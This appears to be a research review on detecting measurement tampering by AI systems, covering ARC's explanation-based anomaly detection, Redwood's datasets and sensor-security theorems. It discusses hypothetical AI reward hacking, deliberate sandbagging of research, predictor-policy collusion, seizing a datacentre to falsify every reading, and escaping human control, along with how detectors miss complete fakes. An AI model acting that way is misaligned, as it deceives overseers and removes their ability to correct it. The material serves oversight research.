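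The latest common cause of two sensors may not be the thing their owner cares about. If two cameras share a cable, their latest common cause is the signal in the cable. For a camera and a pressure plate, it could be "an object with the right look and weight is on the plate". A good enough replica fits that description and produces both readings through a single object, so these two sensors would not expose it. Detecting the replica would take more sensors or the earlier argument about why the object stays the same over time. Christiano expects the real world to supply a much richer set of relationships than this pair provides, and in 2022 he considered the approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation. The center had mostly set the details aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

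### Rob the Robot

Roger and colleagues at Redwood present a similar idea through an imaginary helper called Rob the Robot. Rob understands exactly how the predictor works on the trusted set but knows nothing else, and can answer only formally precise questions. The overseers can't ask Rob whether the diamond is there, because "diamond" has no formal definition. Instead, they give Rob the predictor's computation for one measurement and ask Rob to deduce what the predictor will forecast for the others.

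Suppose the measurement in the Python vault is shine. In a real positive, Rob traces the computation to the familiar step where the predictor computes that the diamond is still in the list. On the trusted set, that step also led to good readings for hardness and description, so Rob deduces that they will be good here too. In the fake positive described earlier, the forecast comes from a shine function that the protector has overwritten to return 5 whatever the vault contains. Rob doesn't recognise this computation, and a function that always returns 5 gives no information about hardness, so Rob can't deduce what the other sensors will show, which is a warning that the positive may be fake.

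Rob must know only the normal mechanism. Some of Redwood's attacks replace the whole vault with a fake one whose properties resemble those of a vault with a diamond inside. A helper who understood fake vaults could find the replacement in the computation for shine and correctly deduce the other two readings, so the overseers would miss the theft. Christiano's rule of taking the lowest score serves the same purpose as this restriction.

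Rob represents an algorithm that nobody has written. Roger and colleagues tested *exclusion fine-tuning*, a simple training method based on the same intuition, but they do not claim that it exploits the structure robustly.

### A predictor that computes the outcome once

Rob can deduce the other readings only if the predictor computes whether the diamond is safe and then uses the result for every sensor. An accurate predictor might instead have separate internal rules for shine, hardness and description, each of which tracks the contents of the vault in its own way. The forecasts would agree in honest cases, but they would not come from a shared outcome variable.

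Redwood's dataset of programs and test cases shows how that could happen. To forecast whether a function passes a particular test, a predictor can check the lines of code that the test runs for mistakes. It can do this for every test without computing whether the function is correct. Roger and colleagues are therefore unsure whether this dataset has the structure that the argument needs. They think the vault and the GPT-4 stories probably do have it. They tried to build their datasets so that forecasting the measurements would naturally involve the outcome, but they know of no simple test that would confirm that they succeeded.

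Their fourth dataset separates this argument from the one about botched tampering. A language model receives a text and a list of conditions, such as "technical tone" or "the text contains an example". Each condition that holds triggers changes to the text. The last condition triggers expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The outcome is whether the last condition holds, and the measurements are whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other conditions can trigger similar changes, so all three features may appear even when the last condition is false. The features in such a fake positive have several sources instead of the single source behind a real positive. Measurements often conflict by chance in this dataset, so conflicts are poor evidence of tampering, but Roger and colleagues think the difference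 in causes is probably present.

They also have doubts about the idea itself. "Computing whether the diamond is safe" may not be coherent without further assumptions about how a predictor represents things. The predictor may also use entirely different mechanisms for the trusted and untrusted sets. In that case, Rob's knowledge of the trusted set would help little with the untrusted one, even for honest plans.

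### The search for explanations

The argument so far depends on being able to define and find an explanation. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove from the weights of a complex predictor that diamonds stay where they are. The Alignment Research Center instead works with heuristic arguments, in which one presumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. For example, if one knows only that each of the two sensors gives a good reading 90% of the time, the default estimate is that both do so 81% of the time. Pointing out that both depend on the diamond raises the estimate to the correct 90%, and the explanation of their agreement is whatever accounts for that increase.

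In 2022 the center split its research roughly equally among three problems: defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real models. Since then, its main test has been whether it can estimate a network's behaviour without running the network on samples. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this test, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the structure of the computation should be able to estimate it at least as well.

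An example from number theory shows the difference between the two approaches. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, Michael Winer considers how many of the numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 540 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 54% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 40 cases beyond the expected 500 then raise the count by only 40 out of about a billion numbers, so the estimate stays at 50%. If the true share were 54%, there should be a reason, and an argument that gives the reason should correct the estimate.

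In Winer's account, the center's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, either for a whole model or for any part of it. This matters for tampering because good readings may have come from a real diamond in every case that overseers have checked, yet the next one could have a different cause.

By 2026 the center had shown that this can work for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how that description changes from layer to layer. Both in theory and in experiments, it estimates the average loss (the network's error score) substantially more efficiently than sampling. But these wide networks have random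 weights and haven't been trained, so they have learned nothing about vaults and contain no outcome variable to find.

Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the default presumptions don't account for. Winer writes that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it appears. One reason for this is that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless, but a record of its training might still help.

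Another difficulty is deciding which regularities need an explanation. David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some regularities have no explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. If we may treat this as a brute fact, it is hard to see why we may not do the same with "the model behaves well" or, in the vault, "the camera and the plate agree". An explanation that assumed the camera and the plate agree would also cover cases where the agreement is faked.

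In a 2026 reply, the center gave a firmer answer than it had a year earlier. It now accepts brute facts only about the data that a model receives from the outside world. Everything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation, including how much a chess model's chances fall when it loses its queen. The center envisages one large explanation for the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network itself. This makes the goal clearer but far more ambitious.

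Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says the center has mostly put it on hold while studying why models perform well at all. Winer can't describe how it would work and reports that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Many colleagues remain optimistic about it.

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes the center's programme as two bets. The first is that good explanations exist for every computational phenomenon, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that people can find them for neural networks with reasonable resources, which Christiano puts at less than even odds. Christiano still believes that explanations would help developers define training goals in terms of the causes of regularities, the idea behind the vault argument. The center has spent little time on that idea recently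 because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

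## The case against: complete fakes and tasks without good sensors

Both arguments depend on the assumptions that a tamperer has several separate things to fake and that the predictor's computation looks different when the diamond is gone. Sceptics question both assumptions. Some also doubt that overseers could measure most valuable work well enough for either argument to apply.

### One place that holds every reading

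If a vault has a hundred cameras but all the footage goes through one computer, whoever controls that computer controls all the footage. Paul Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, gives the most general version of this problem. Developers train on the readings in a dataset, which is stored in a datacentre. If a "sensor reading" simply means an entry in that dataset, an AI that seized the datacentre would control every reading and could erase any evidence of the takeover that the sensors had recorded. The camera and the pressure plate might both register the diamond's theft, and the dataset would still show the diamond as safe. Because all the readings pass through the same place, a failed attempt to tamper with them need not leave conflicting readings.

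*Returning to ARC* gives a reason an AI might attempt this. Developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, so a model that seeks reward and avoids penalties has an incentive to prevent detection. Escaping human control would be one way to cheat without being penalised. Better sensors might therefore only postpone the problem. Christiano worries that developers could keep improving their measurements and end up with AI systems that work well for a long time before suddenly disempowering humanity.

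Defining a reading as what the camera recorded at the time isn't enough. In every training case the camera's recording matched the entry in the dataset, so the training data doesn't determine which of the two the predictor has learned to forecast. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar difficulty with imaginary sensors. Overseers might train a model to forecast a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it about sensors that nobody has installed. Every sensor described in training existed, so when asked about one that doesn't, the model might forecast what the dataset would contain if someone had typed in that description. That forecast would carry no information about the diamond.

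Christiano also describes some possible defences. Developers could install many redundant sensors, study how each might fail and use other AI systems to help. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace. Overseers also wouldn't need a sensor that reliably detects a takeover, because they would only have to decide whether a particular record of actions and observations might involve tampering, and they could reject anything that looked odd. Many of the most worrying plans also require the AI to create or recruit another agent to do the tampering, and overseers could watch for that step.

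Another defence is to make the sensors so robust that nobody could corrupt them by accident. A successful attack would then require a policy that aims at tampering, and that aim might be detectable in the policy's computation even if the tampering were not detectable in the predictor's. Christiano objects that a policy might propose plans that succeed without distinguishing between the ways they succeed. He is also uneasy about relying on strong defences at all, because the most capable AI systems in such a world would tamper if they could, and one mistaken assumption might let them.

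Overseers could keep some sensors secret and never ask the AI to predict them. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this would work for long, because an AI may find the sensors or infer their likely locations from its overseers' past behaviour. No sensor would help in an extreme case the center imagines, in which tiny machines replace everything in the room with replicas and respond to tests. If someone cracked an egg, the machines would make the sound and quickly produce a yolk.

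After the event, another AI could propose a series of experimental steps that should reveal any tampering, but those steps might themselves create suspicious evidence in a room where nothing was wrong. Overseers would therefore have to treat such evidence as alarming only if it took few steps to produce. The Alignment Research Center shows how this rule could fail. Suppose that $10N + 100$ steps of tampering take $N$ steps to expose. Then 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to expose, but 1,100 steps take 100. If someone could produce equally suspicious evidence in an untouched room in fewer than 100 steps, the heavily tampered room would look safer than the untouched one.

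Roger and colleagues share part of this worry. They are more confident about tampering made up of separate parts that the predictor must model individually than about tampering that can interfere with every measurement at once. The argument about causes holds up better when the tampering reaches all the sensors by one route. If a forecast of good readings depends on a seized datacentre, it does not depend on the diamond, whether or not the attack could have failed visibly. But applying this argument requires a method for inspecting causes, which nobody has built yet.

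### A predictor without doubts

Even when a tamperer must fake each sensor separately, the predictor may predict with near certainty that every fake will work. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that it assigns each of three independent fakes a 97% chance of success. It then assigns an 8.7% probability to conflicting readings. That probability falls to 3% if each fake has a 99% chance of success, and to 0.3% if each has a 99.9% chance.

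By comparison, an honest plan has about a 3% risk of conflict if each sensor misreads 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. A tamperer who replaces the readings in software may avoid the faulty hardware. The tampering plan therefore has a lower predicted risk of conflict than the honest one once the predictor is more than 99% sure that each fake will work.

Searching for a good plan makes this worse. A search that favours high predicted scores will tend to reject tampering plans to which the predictor assigns a lower chance of success and keep those it rates as almost certain to work. The trace would then be faintest in the plans that an AI carries out. Experiments are needed to show whether training has this effect on real models.

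One reply is that the trace may survive in the predictor's internal steps, as it plausibly does in the vault programs. This is less clear for a predictor that has processed many examples of the same trick, because it could have learned to predict good readings directly from the trick.

Roger and colleagues mention some ways to recover the missing signal. A developer could combine detectors built on models of several sizes, because weaker predictors may still be uncertain where a stronger one no longer is. A developer could also track how a forecast changes as predictors improve. Suppose weak predictors forecast that the vault will look empty because they can model the theft but not the camera hack. A predictor strong enough to model the hack would suddenly forecast a diamond, and the developer could detect the tampering from that jump. This method requires measurements whose forecasts otherwise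 change slowly, and nobody knows whether developers can construct them for most tasks.

If the AI rarely fails visibly, developers could also train a version with a smaller penalty for conflicting readings and let it tamper in a safer test environment. This would give a detector more examples of partial tampering to learn from, but the examples alone wouldn't make a confident predictor rate a successful plan as risky.

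David Matolcsi, a former Alignment Research Center researcher, describes a test that doesn't require the predictor to be uncertain about the full plan. Overseers would delete some of the plan's actions and ask the predictor what the cameras would then show. If they deleted the step that locks the vault door, the robber would get the diamond and both cameras would show an empty pedestal. If they deleted the half of a tampering plan that tampers with the second camera, the two cameras would disagree.

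Matolcsi likes the idea but sees several obstacles. A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion subsets, although an efficient search might not need to try them all. A harder case is an AI that hires people to do the tampering. Deleting some of its actions may mean that nobody gets hired, so the cameras show the theft. The center's answer is to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how that would work for honest plans. A lock protects a diamond partly because gravity is constant, and it is hard to guess what the cameras would show if one deleted that fact from the explanation.

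### A predictor that never represents the diamond

The second argument is easiest to apply if the predictor contains an outcome variable, but an accurate predictor may not have one. In the Alignment Research Center's comparison, a very simple predictor might treat objects as basic and have an entry for the diamond. A more complex one might simulate physics, representing the diamond as one arrangement of atoms among many, and might not have a single variable for whether the diamond is safe.

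A more ordinary case is a predictor that checks only the lines of code each test runs. For example, a function meant to return a number's absolute value might return negative numbers unchanged. If the tests use only 3 and 5, they never run the faulty line. The predictor can correctly predict, without reading that line, that both tests will pass, so a method that searches the predictor for information about whether the function works has nothing to find.

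The results on Redwood's dataset of short programs fit that explanation but don't establish it. The detectors did poorly even when Roger and colleagues gave them the correct labels, which real overseers wouldn't have. The predictors also predicted the test results poorly, so the task may have been too hard for the models.

Redwood's researchers constructed a counterexample to their own method, exclusion fine-tuning, in which the predictor makes a forecast for each sensor and another for whether all the readings will be good. Developers continue to train the individual forecasts on every case. They train the overall forecast on the trusted set and on untrusted cases with at least one bad reading. They leave out untrusted cases in which all readings are good, because those may include fakes. To be accurate, the individual forecasts must still use clues about tampering. The hope is that the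 overall forecast will stop depending on those clues and depend only on the diamond. A fake positive would then get three good individual forecasts and a bad overall one.

This depends on how the predictor computes the overall forecast. In the counterexample, each sensor has an OR node, which forecasts a good reading if the diamond is safe or if someone has faked that sensor. An AND node then forecasts that all the readings will be good if every OR node forecasts a good reading.

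| Case | Diamond safe? | Faked sensors | OR nodes (shine, hardness, description) | AND node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Yes | None | Good, good, good | All good |
| Fake positive | No | All three | Good, good, good | All good |
| Partial tampering | No | Shine and description | Good, bad, good | Not all good |

The model uses the AND node on trusted cases and the OR nodes on untrusted cases, so training creates no pressure to remove any part of the circuit, and the overall forecast for a fake positive stays good. From the OR nodes onward, the computation is the same for real and fake positives.

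The circuit shows that a detector can fail even when the predictor computes an outcome variable, if the detector looks in the wrong place. Not every detector would necessarily fail. In the version above, the predictor still computes whether the diamond is safe before the OR nodes, so a method that traced the forecast back far enough could find the difference. Exclusion fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the Python vault, but this doesn't show that it works as intended. Roger and colleagues got 0.90 from a version that kept only part of the procedure, so they doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

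Roger and colleagues hope that in realistic cases, the measurements depend on more than whether either the real outcome or tampering occurred. A predictor that has to forecast a whole video or text must predict more than whether each sensor reads "good". In the dataset of rewritten texts, for example, the real outcome adds "expressions of joy", while a fake might add "excitement". Both count as positive emotions, but a model that predicts the words has to treat them differently. Roger and colleagues think that if enough complex computation lies between the outcome and the measurements, and tampering uses separate computation, even tampering that corrupts everything in a single act should be detectable. They warn that this part of their reasoning may not make sense and that they had trouble explaining it in person.

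The Alignment Research Center's answer is to look for an explanation of the forecast rather than a variable labelled "diamond". Such an explanation could explain why the cameras agree even if the forecast comes from a simulation of atoms. Experiments on simpler methods suggest that detection depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that was effective across all the models and tasks they tested.

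### Where tampering ends

Oliver Daniels, a researcher who has worked with Redwood's datasets, objects that the definition of tampering is too vague. Roger and colleagues call it reward hacking when an AI does something bad and still gets a high reward, and they divide it into two kinds. In specification gaming, the bad action earns a high reward under the developers' written rule. In reward tampering, the rule would give a low reward, but the training process receives a high one.

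By these definitions, hacking a camera is specification gaming if the developers wrote "reward the AI when a diamond appears to be in the vault", but reward tampering if they wrote "reward the AI when a diamond is in the vault". Roger and colleagues accept this. Daniels replies that if measurement tampering can be specification gaming, it is unclear how it differs from any other exploitation of a flawed objective, or in what sense the measurements are robust.

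Redwood's requirement that the measurements wouldn't all fail together by chance rules out the doubling function that happened to pass both of its tests. It does less to settle intermediate cases, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Here the AI hasn't altered the tests, yet they all pass for the wrong reason. If one stored answer were wrong, the failed test would look like an ordinary bug, so the argument about conflicting readings would help little.

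Redwood's researchers have since acknowledged that they have no precise definition for deciding whether a given dataset has the right structure. The claim that tampering is easier to detect applies only to cases with that structure, so a developer who can't tell whether a task has it doesn't know whether to expect the advantage.

### Tasks that sensors cannot cover

Daniels's broader objection is that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want advanced AI to do. Redwood's researchers are much more optimistic. They expect that detecting tampering would be enough to oversee quite powerful systems on many tasks, as long as overseers can measure the outcome reliably when there is no tampering. Daniels still considers tampering an important problem and a useful test case for oversight methods.

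Redwood's example is an AI that runs a power plant. It might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters. These failures are concrete, show up quickly, and can be checked in many ways, from fuel consumption to the grid's records. A human overseer would see the AI's inputs and outputs, along with measurements of every consequence that matters for judging its work. Developers would then use a tampering detector to train the AI not to tamper with those measurements.

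Roger and colleagues concede that this covers only concrete outcomes that people clearly understand and that appear soon after the AI acts, probably within a week in most cases. Measuring some outcomes in several ways would also be too difficult or expensive.

A commenter on their work asked what would happen if the power plant's AI tried to take over the world to stop anyone from shutting the plant down, since overseers can monitor only a small part of the world. One of the researchers replied that a takeover requiring many actions over a long period should, before it succeeds, have measurable effects on the part of the world that the AI can influence. If an AI escaped in a few actions, however, readings taken afterwards would come too late. Overseers could check predicted readings before allowing an action, but this would fail if the predictor's errors tended to coincide with takeover attempts,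 for example because the predictor and the policy were colluding.

Fabien Roger has also described a way to extend the approach beyond physical sensors. Human raters would receive a detailed report of everything an AI did and its effects on, say, a codebase or a factory. Their ratings would be the reward, and a tampering detector would protect the whole process, including the raters, from manipulation. Overseers could then reward work that no simple sensor can score, though the raters would still need to judge the work well when nobody has misled them.

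Roger and colleagues give research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as an example of a task that may lack good sensors. An AI might have strong intuitions about how to solve the problem that it can't put into terms people can check. People might also recognise good research only once a full solution exists, and be very bad at judging the steps that lead to it. An AI could then deliberately produce mediocre research without tampering with any measurement, so even a perfect tampering detector would find nothing. The records would correctly show that the AI had delivered its reports, and the raters would sincerely approve of them.

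In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Better sensors would not help with either problem, because people would still lack a reliable way to judge the work itself.

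## How many sensors must be corrupted before a fake is invisible?

For tasks with good sensors, control engineers have formalized the argument about conflicting readings as theorems. They run power grids, water plants and factories on readings that faults or intruders may have corrupted, so they need to know which corruptions they can detect by comparing the readings.

### The residual check

The standard model describes the true state of a system by a list of numbers $x$ and the sensor readings by another list $z$:

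$$z = Hx + a$$

The matrix $H$ specifies how much each part of the state contributes to each reading, and $a$ is the corruption, which is zero for every uncorrupted sensor. In a power grid, $H$ depends on the layout of the network, the positions of the meters and the electrical properties of the lines, as *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains. Engineers therefore know $H$ before any reading arrives.

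A computer finds the state $\hat{x}$ whose predicted readings $H\hat{x}$ are closest to the actual readings $z$. The difference, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is called the residual. If the sensors have no noise, a nonzero residual means that no state fits all the readings, so at least one reading is wrong.

Suppose the corruption equals $Hc$ for some list of numbers $c$. The readings are then $Hx + Hc = H(x + c)$, which is exactly what uncorrupted sensors would report if the state were $x + c$, so the residual is zero. Conversely, if the residual is zero, then $z = H\hat{x}$, so the corruption is $z - Hx = H(\hat{x} - x)$, which has the same form. The check therefore misses a corruption exactly when it matches the effect of a real change of state on the readings. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) notes that the check is generally good enough for a single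 random error but can fail when someone corrupts several measurements in a coordinated way.

The simplest case is three sensors that measure the same quantity. $H$ is then a column of three ones, and the best fit is the average of the readings. If the true value is 5, the check gives:

| Corruption | Readings | Best fit | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add 2 to one reading | 7, 5, 5 | 17/3 | 4/3, −2/3, −2/3 |
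| Add 2 to two readings | 7, 7, 5 | 19/3 | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 |
| Add 2 to all three | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

The middle two rows show partial tampering, and the last shows complete tampering. In the third row, the check still detects a problem, but the only untampered sensor has the largest residual, so an owner who went with the majority would throw away the correct reading.

### Detecting a fake and recovering the truth

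If $p$ noiseless sensors measure the same quantity and at least one is honest, any false reading will differ from the honest one, so overseers can detect tampering with up to $p - 1$ sensors. To recover the true value, they need more than half of the sensors to be honest. If four sensors read 7, 7, 5 and 5, overseers can tell that someone has interfered, but not whether the true value is 7 or 5.

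In most systems, which have several unknown quantities, the number of sensors matters less than how many of them respond to each possible change. If the vault holds a gold bar as well as the diamond, each might rest on its own scale, with a third scale under the floor weighing both together. A false weight for the diamond makes the three readings inconsistent unless another scale is also wrong by a matching amount. Corrupting two of the three scales can therefore make all the readings fit a false state, whereas three sensors measuring a single quantity would all have to be corrupted.

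Engineers define a measurement's security index as the smallest number of measurements, including that one, that someone would have to corrupt to falsify it unnoticed. Each of the three scales has an index of two. A measurement with an index of one is called critical, because no other sensor can be used to check it. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012) describes how operators can use the index to find weak points and decide where to spend a limited protection budget. In the vault, adding a second scale under the diamond would raise the index of the diamond's first scale to three but leave the gold bar's at two. Securing any two of the original three scales would give more protection, because two genuine readings determine both weights and so would expose any false reading from the third.

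Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the general theorem on recovery. Their system changes over time. A known matrix $A$ turns each state into the next, and a known matrix $C$, which plays the role of $H$, turns each state into readings from $p$ sensors. Up to $q$ of these sensors may report anything at all, but the set of corrupt sensors stays the same. From $T$ rounds of readings, overseers can recover the state if and only if every nonzero state $v$ satisfies

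$$\big|\,\text{supp}(Cv) \cup \text{supp}(CAv) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}v)\,\big| > 2q$$

Here "supp" means the set of sensors with nonzero readings. The vector $v$ is the difference between two possible states, so the theorem requires any two states to produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that two states differ in only $2q$ sensors. Half of those sensors report what the first state would produce, and the other half report what the second would. Either state could be the true one, with $q$ corrupt sensors in each case, so the readings aren't enough to identify it. Detecting a fake requires only half as many differing sensors, because if every pair of states differs in more than $q$ sensors, corrupting $q$ of them cannot make a false state fit all the readings.

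Taking readings over several time steps can make it possible to correct for more corrupt sensors. For example, suppose a cart on a track has five sensors that report only its position. Its speed affects none of the first readings, but it affects all five one step later. Two rounds of readings are therefore enough to recover both position and speed, even if two sensors are corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues also show that the number of corrupt sensors that can be corrected for stops growing once there are as many rounds as quantities in the state.

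Let $s$ be the smallest number of sensors in which any two states differ. The table compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | $s$ | Corrupt sensors always detected | Corrupt sensors that still allow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sensors of one quantity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 sensors of one quantity | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 position sensors on a moving cart | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Diamond, gold and floor scales | 2 | 1 | 0 |

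Recovery is impossible in general once half of the sensors are corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of $A$ and $C$ reach this limit, meaning that randomly chosen matrices would do so with probability 1. The three scales are an exception because the weights stay constant, so later readings add no information. Real systems are not random, so a designer has to check each one. This can be slow because the straightforward method may need to examine $2^p$ matrices, which is more than a billion for 30 sensors.

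### What noise hides

Real sensors are never perfectly accurate, so the residual is rarely zero even when nobody has interfered. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) describes how operators choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, then use the chi-squared distribution to calculate how large a residual should trigger an alarm.

Noise makes a false reading harder to catch, as the three-sensor example shows. Suppose someone adds 2 to one reading and the operators accept false alarms in 1% of checks. If the noise in each sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1, the check catches the false reading almost every time. At 0.5 it catches about 65% of such readings, and at 1 only about 12%. The operators could catch more by lowering the threshold, but that would also cause more false alarms, and even a 1% rate means 36 an hour if the check runs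 every second.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues measured how much harm an adversary can do while staying within the detector's tolerance. They used a room-sized water treatment plant where a pump adds acid whenever a sensor reports that the pH is too high. If the pH falls below 5, the water damages filters and pipes. They assumed the adversary knows the detector's model and thresholds and always stays below the alarm level. Such an adversary is never detected, so they measured how fast it could push the plant away from its proper state and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

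With the best of three models, an undetected falsification took more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely, but a slower drift gives people more time to notice it by other means.

A second improvement is to add up small deviations instead of judging each one separately. A common version keeps a running total

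$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

where $r_k$ is the latest residual and $\delta$ is an allowance for normal noise. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. Suppose a reading is wrong by 0.3 at every step. A check that tolerates errors of up to 1 would never notice. With $\delta = 0.1$ the total grows by 0.2 per step, so it passes a limit of 2 at the 11th. An error of 0.1 would still go unnoticed forever. In a water tank at the same plant, Urbina and colleagues found that a running total could prevent an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. A check without memory could do so only at the price of a large number of false alarms.

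Some faults are large but brief, such as when a car's satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues have each sensor report a range that should contain the true value. If two ranges do not overlap, at least one sensor is wrong. To avoid treating every brief fault as an attack, they allow each sensor a certain number of faults in a given period. If two sensors may each be wrong once in any three readings, faults can explain two disagreements in three readings, but not three. This reduces the false alarms from broken sensors described in the earlier calculation, but a fake short enough to pass for a fault goes undetected.

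How much these tolerances matter for AI depends on the task. A diamond is either in the vault or not, so a slightly false reading is of little use to a thief. An AI that runs a power plant could overstate the plant's output by a fraction of a per cent every day without triggering an alarm.

### Challenges that nobody can predict

Comparing readings cannot expose a fake that matches a state the system could really be in, no matter how many sensors there are. But the defender can disturb the system in a way that nobody else can predict and check whether the readings change in response.

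In 2010, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant spin until they broke. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop so that the control room saw normal operation. The replayed readings were consistent with one another because they had once been genuine. But a recording can't show the effects of anything that happens after it is made. The owner of a vault could therefore detect looped footage by switching a lamp on and off at random moments and checking whether the flashes appear.

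Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, gave this idea a mathematical guarantee. In their simplest case, a single sensor reports a single quantity that evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_{t+1}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are known numbers, $u_t$ is the control signal and $w_{t+1}$ is random noise. If a dishonest sensor can work out the control signal, it can report a simulated system that no test of its reports can distinguish from the real one. To prevent this, the controller adds a small random nudge $e_t$ to each control signal and keeps its value secret. It then subtracts the part of each report that it can predict and checks the variance of the remainder, both with and without the effect of the nudge.

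Suppose that $b = 1$ and that the noise and the nudges each have a variance of 1:

| Variance of the remainder | Honest sensor | Simulated reports that ignore the nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge left in | 2 | 1 |
| Nudge taken out | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the nudges reduces the variance of honest reports, which contain them, but increases the variance of simulated reports, which don't. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that if the reports pass both tests in the long run, the average power of any distortion is zero. They extended the result to systems in which every sensor is dishonest. A residual check can't handle that case because it needs at least one honest sensor, but here the defender can rely on its own secret nudges instead.

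The guarantee holds only if the device that applies the nudges is uncorrupted, the nudges stay secret, and the defender knows how the system responds to them. The theorem also concerns linear systems and long-run averages, so a real test over a limited time would still need tolerances and produce some false alarms.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, built a physical challenge-response test for sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back, such as the magnetic sensors that track a car's wheel speed. At random moments the sensor stops transmitting. Any signal it still picks up, beyond the normal fading of its own, must come from someone else. A spoofer who notices the silence will try to stop too, but hardware takes time to switch off. In more than 30 experiments, a sensor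 taking 10,000 samples per second reliably detected false signals that lingered for 500 to 700 microseconds, and a sensor taking 30,000 reliably detected ones that lingered for 100 to 200 microseconds.

This works only if the timing is unpredictable, the model of the sensor's fading is accurate, and the sensor samples quickly enough to catch the spoofer's delay. Shoukry and colleagues also assume the attacker can reach only the physical signal, not the sensor's hardware or software. An AI that controlled the software would not face the same delay.

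*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, June 2026) studies how to check that a graphics processor has multiplied two large matrices $A$ and $B$ correctly. A checker can avoid repeating the whole calculation by choosing a random list of numbers $x$, called a probe (unrelated to the classifiers of the same name), and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$, where $C$ is the claimed product. If $C$ contains an error $E$, the two results differ by $Ex$. For any one probe, there are large errors for which $Ex$ is zero, so someone who knows the probe in advance can choose an error that the check misses, just as the residual check misses every corruption of the form $Hc$.

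A random probe that nobody knows beforehand is unlikely to miss a given error. Alpay and Başaran found that only errors within the allowance for rounding could then stay hidden, about 0.1% of the output for 16-bit numbers and 0.5% for 8-bit ones. But if the checker publishes the probe in advance so that others can repeat the check, this limit no longer holds, and a product that was wrong by 50% passed. When they put the same error on four identical copies, all four passed and agreed with one another. Agreement between copies is therefore no evidence that they are correct if one person could have changed them all. Storing every reading in one datacentre creates the same problem.

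The checker can solve this problem without keeping any secret. It computes the probe from the claimed product, using a hash function, so any change to the product also changes the probe. This method rejected all four false copies. The check works as long as nobody can fit the product to the probe, and a checker can ensure this by setting the probe only after the product is fixed.

The same principle applies to tests of AI-written code. Redwood's doubling function passed both addition tests because each added a number to itself. If overseers drew two digits at random after the AI had submitted the function, it would give the right answer only when the digits were equal, which happens 10% of the time. It would have a 0.1% chance of passing three such tests. Random tests would almost always stop the function from earning the reward, though they would not show whether the AI had made an honest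 mistake or tried to cheat.

### Overseers who do not know H

The theorems support the first half of Redwood's case, that tampering with only some of the relevant sensors leaves a conflict. They also give designers a reason to value sensors' independence over their number. The thresholds depend only on how many sensors are corrupted, regardless of how hard each is to corrupt, so a designer should count cameras that share one computer as a single sensor.

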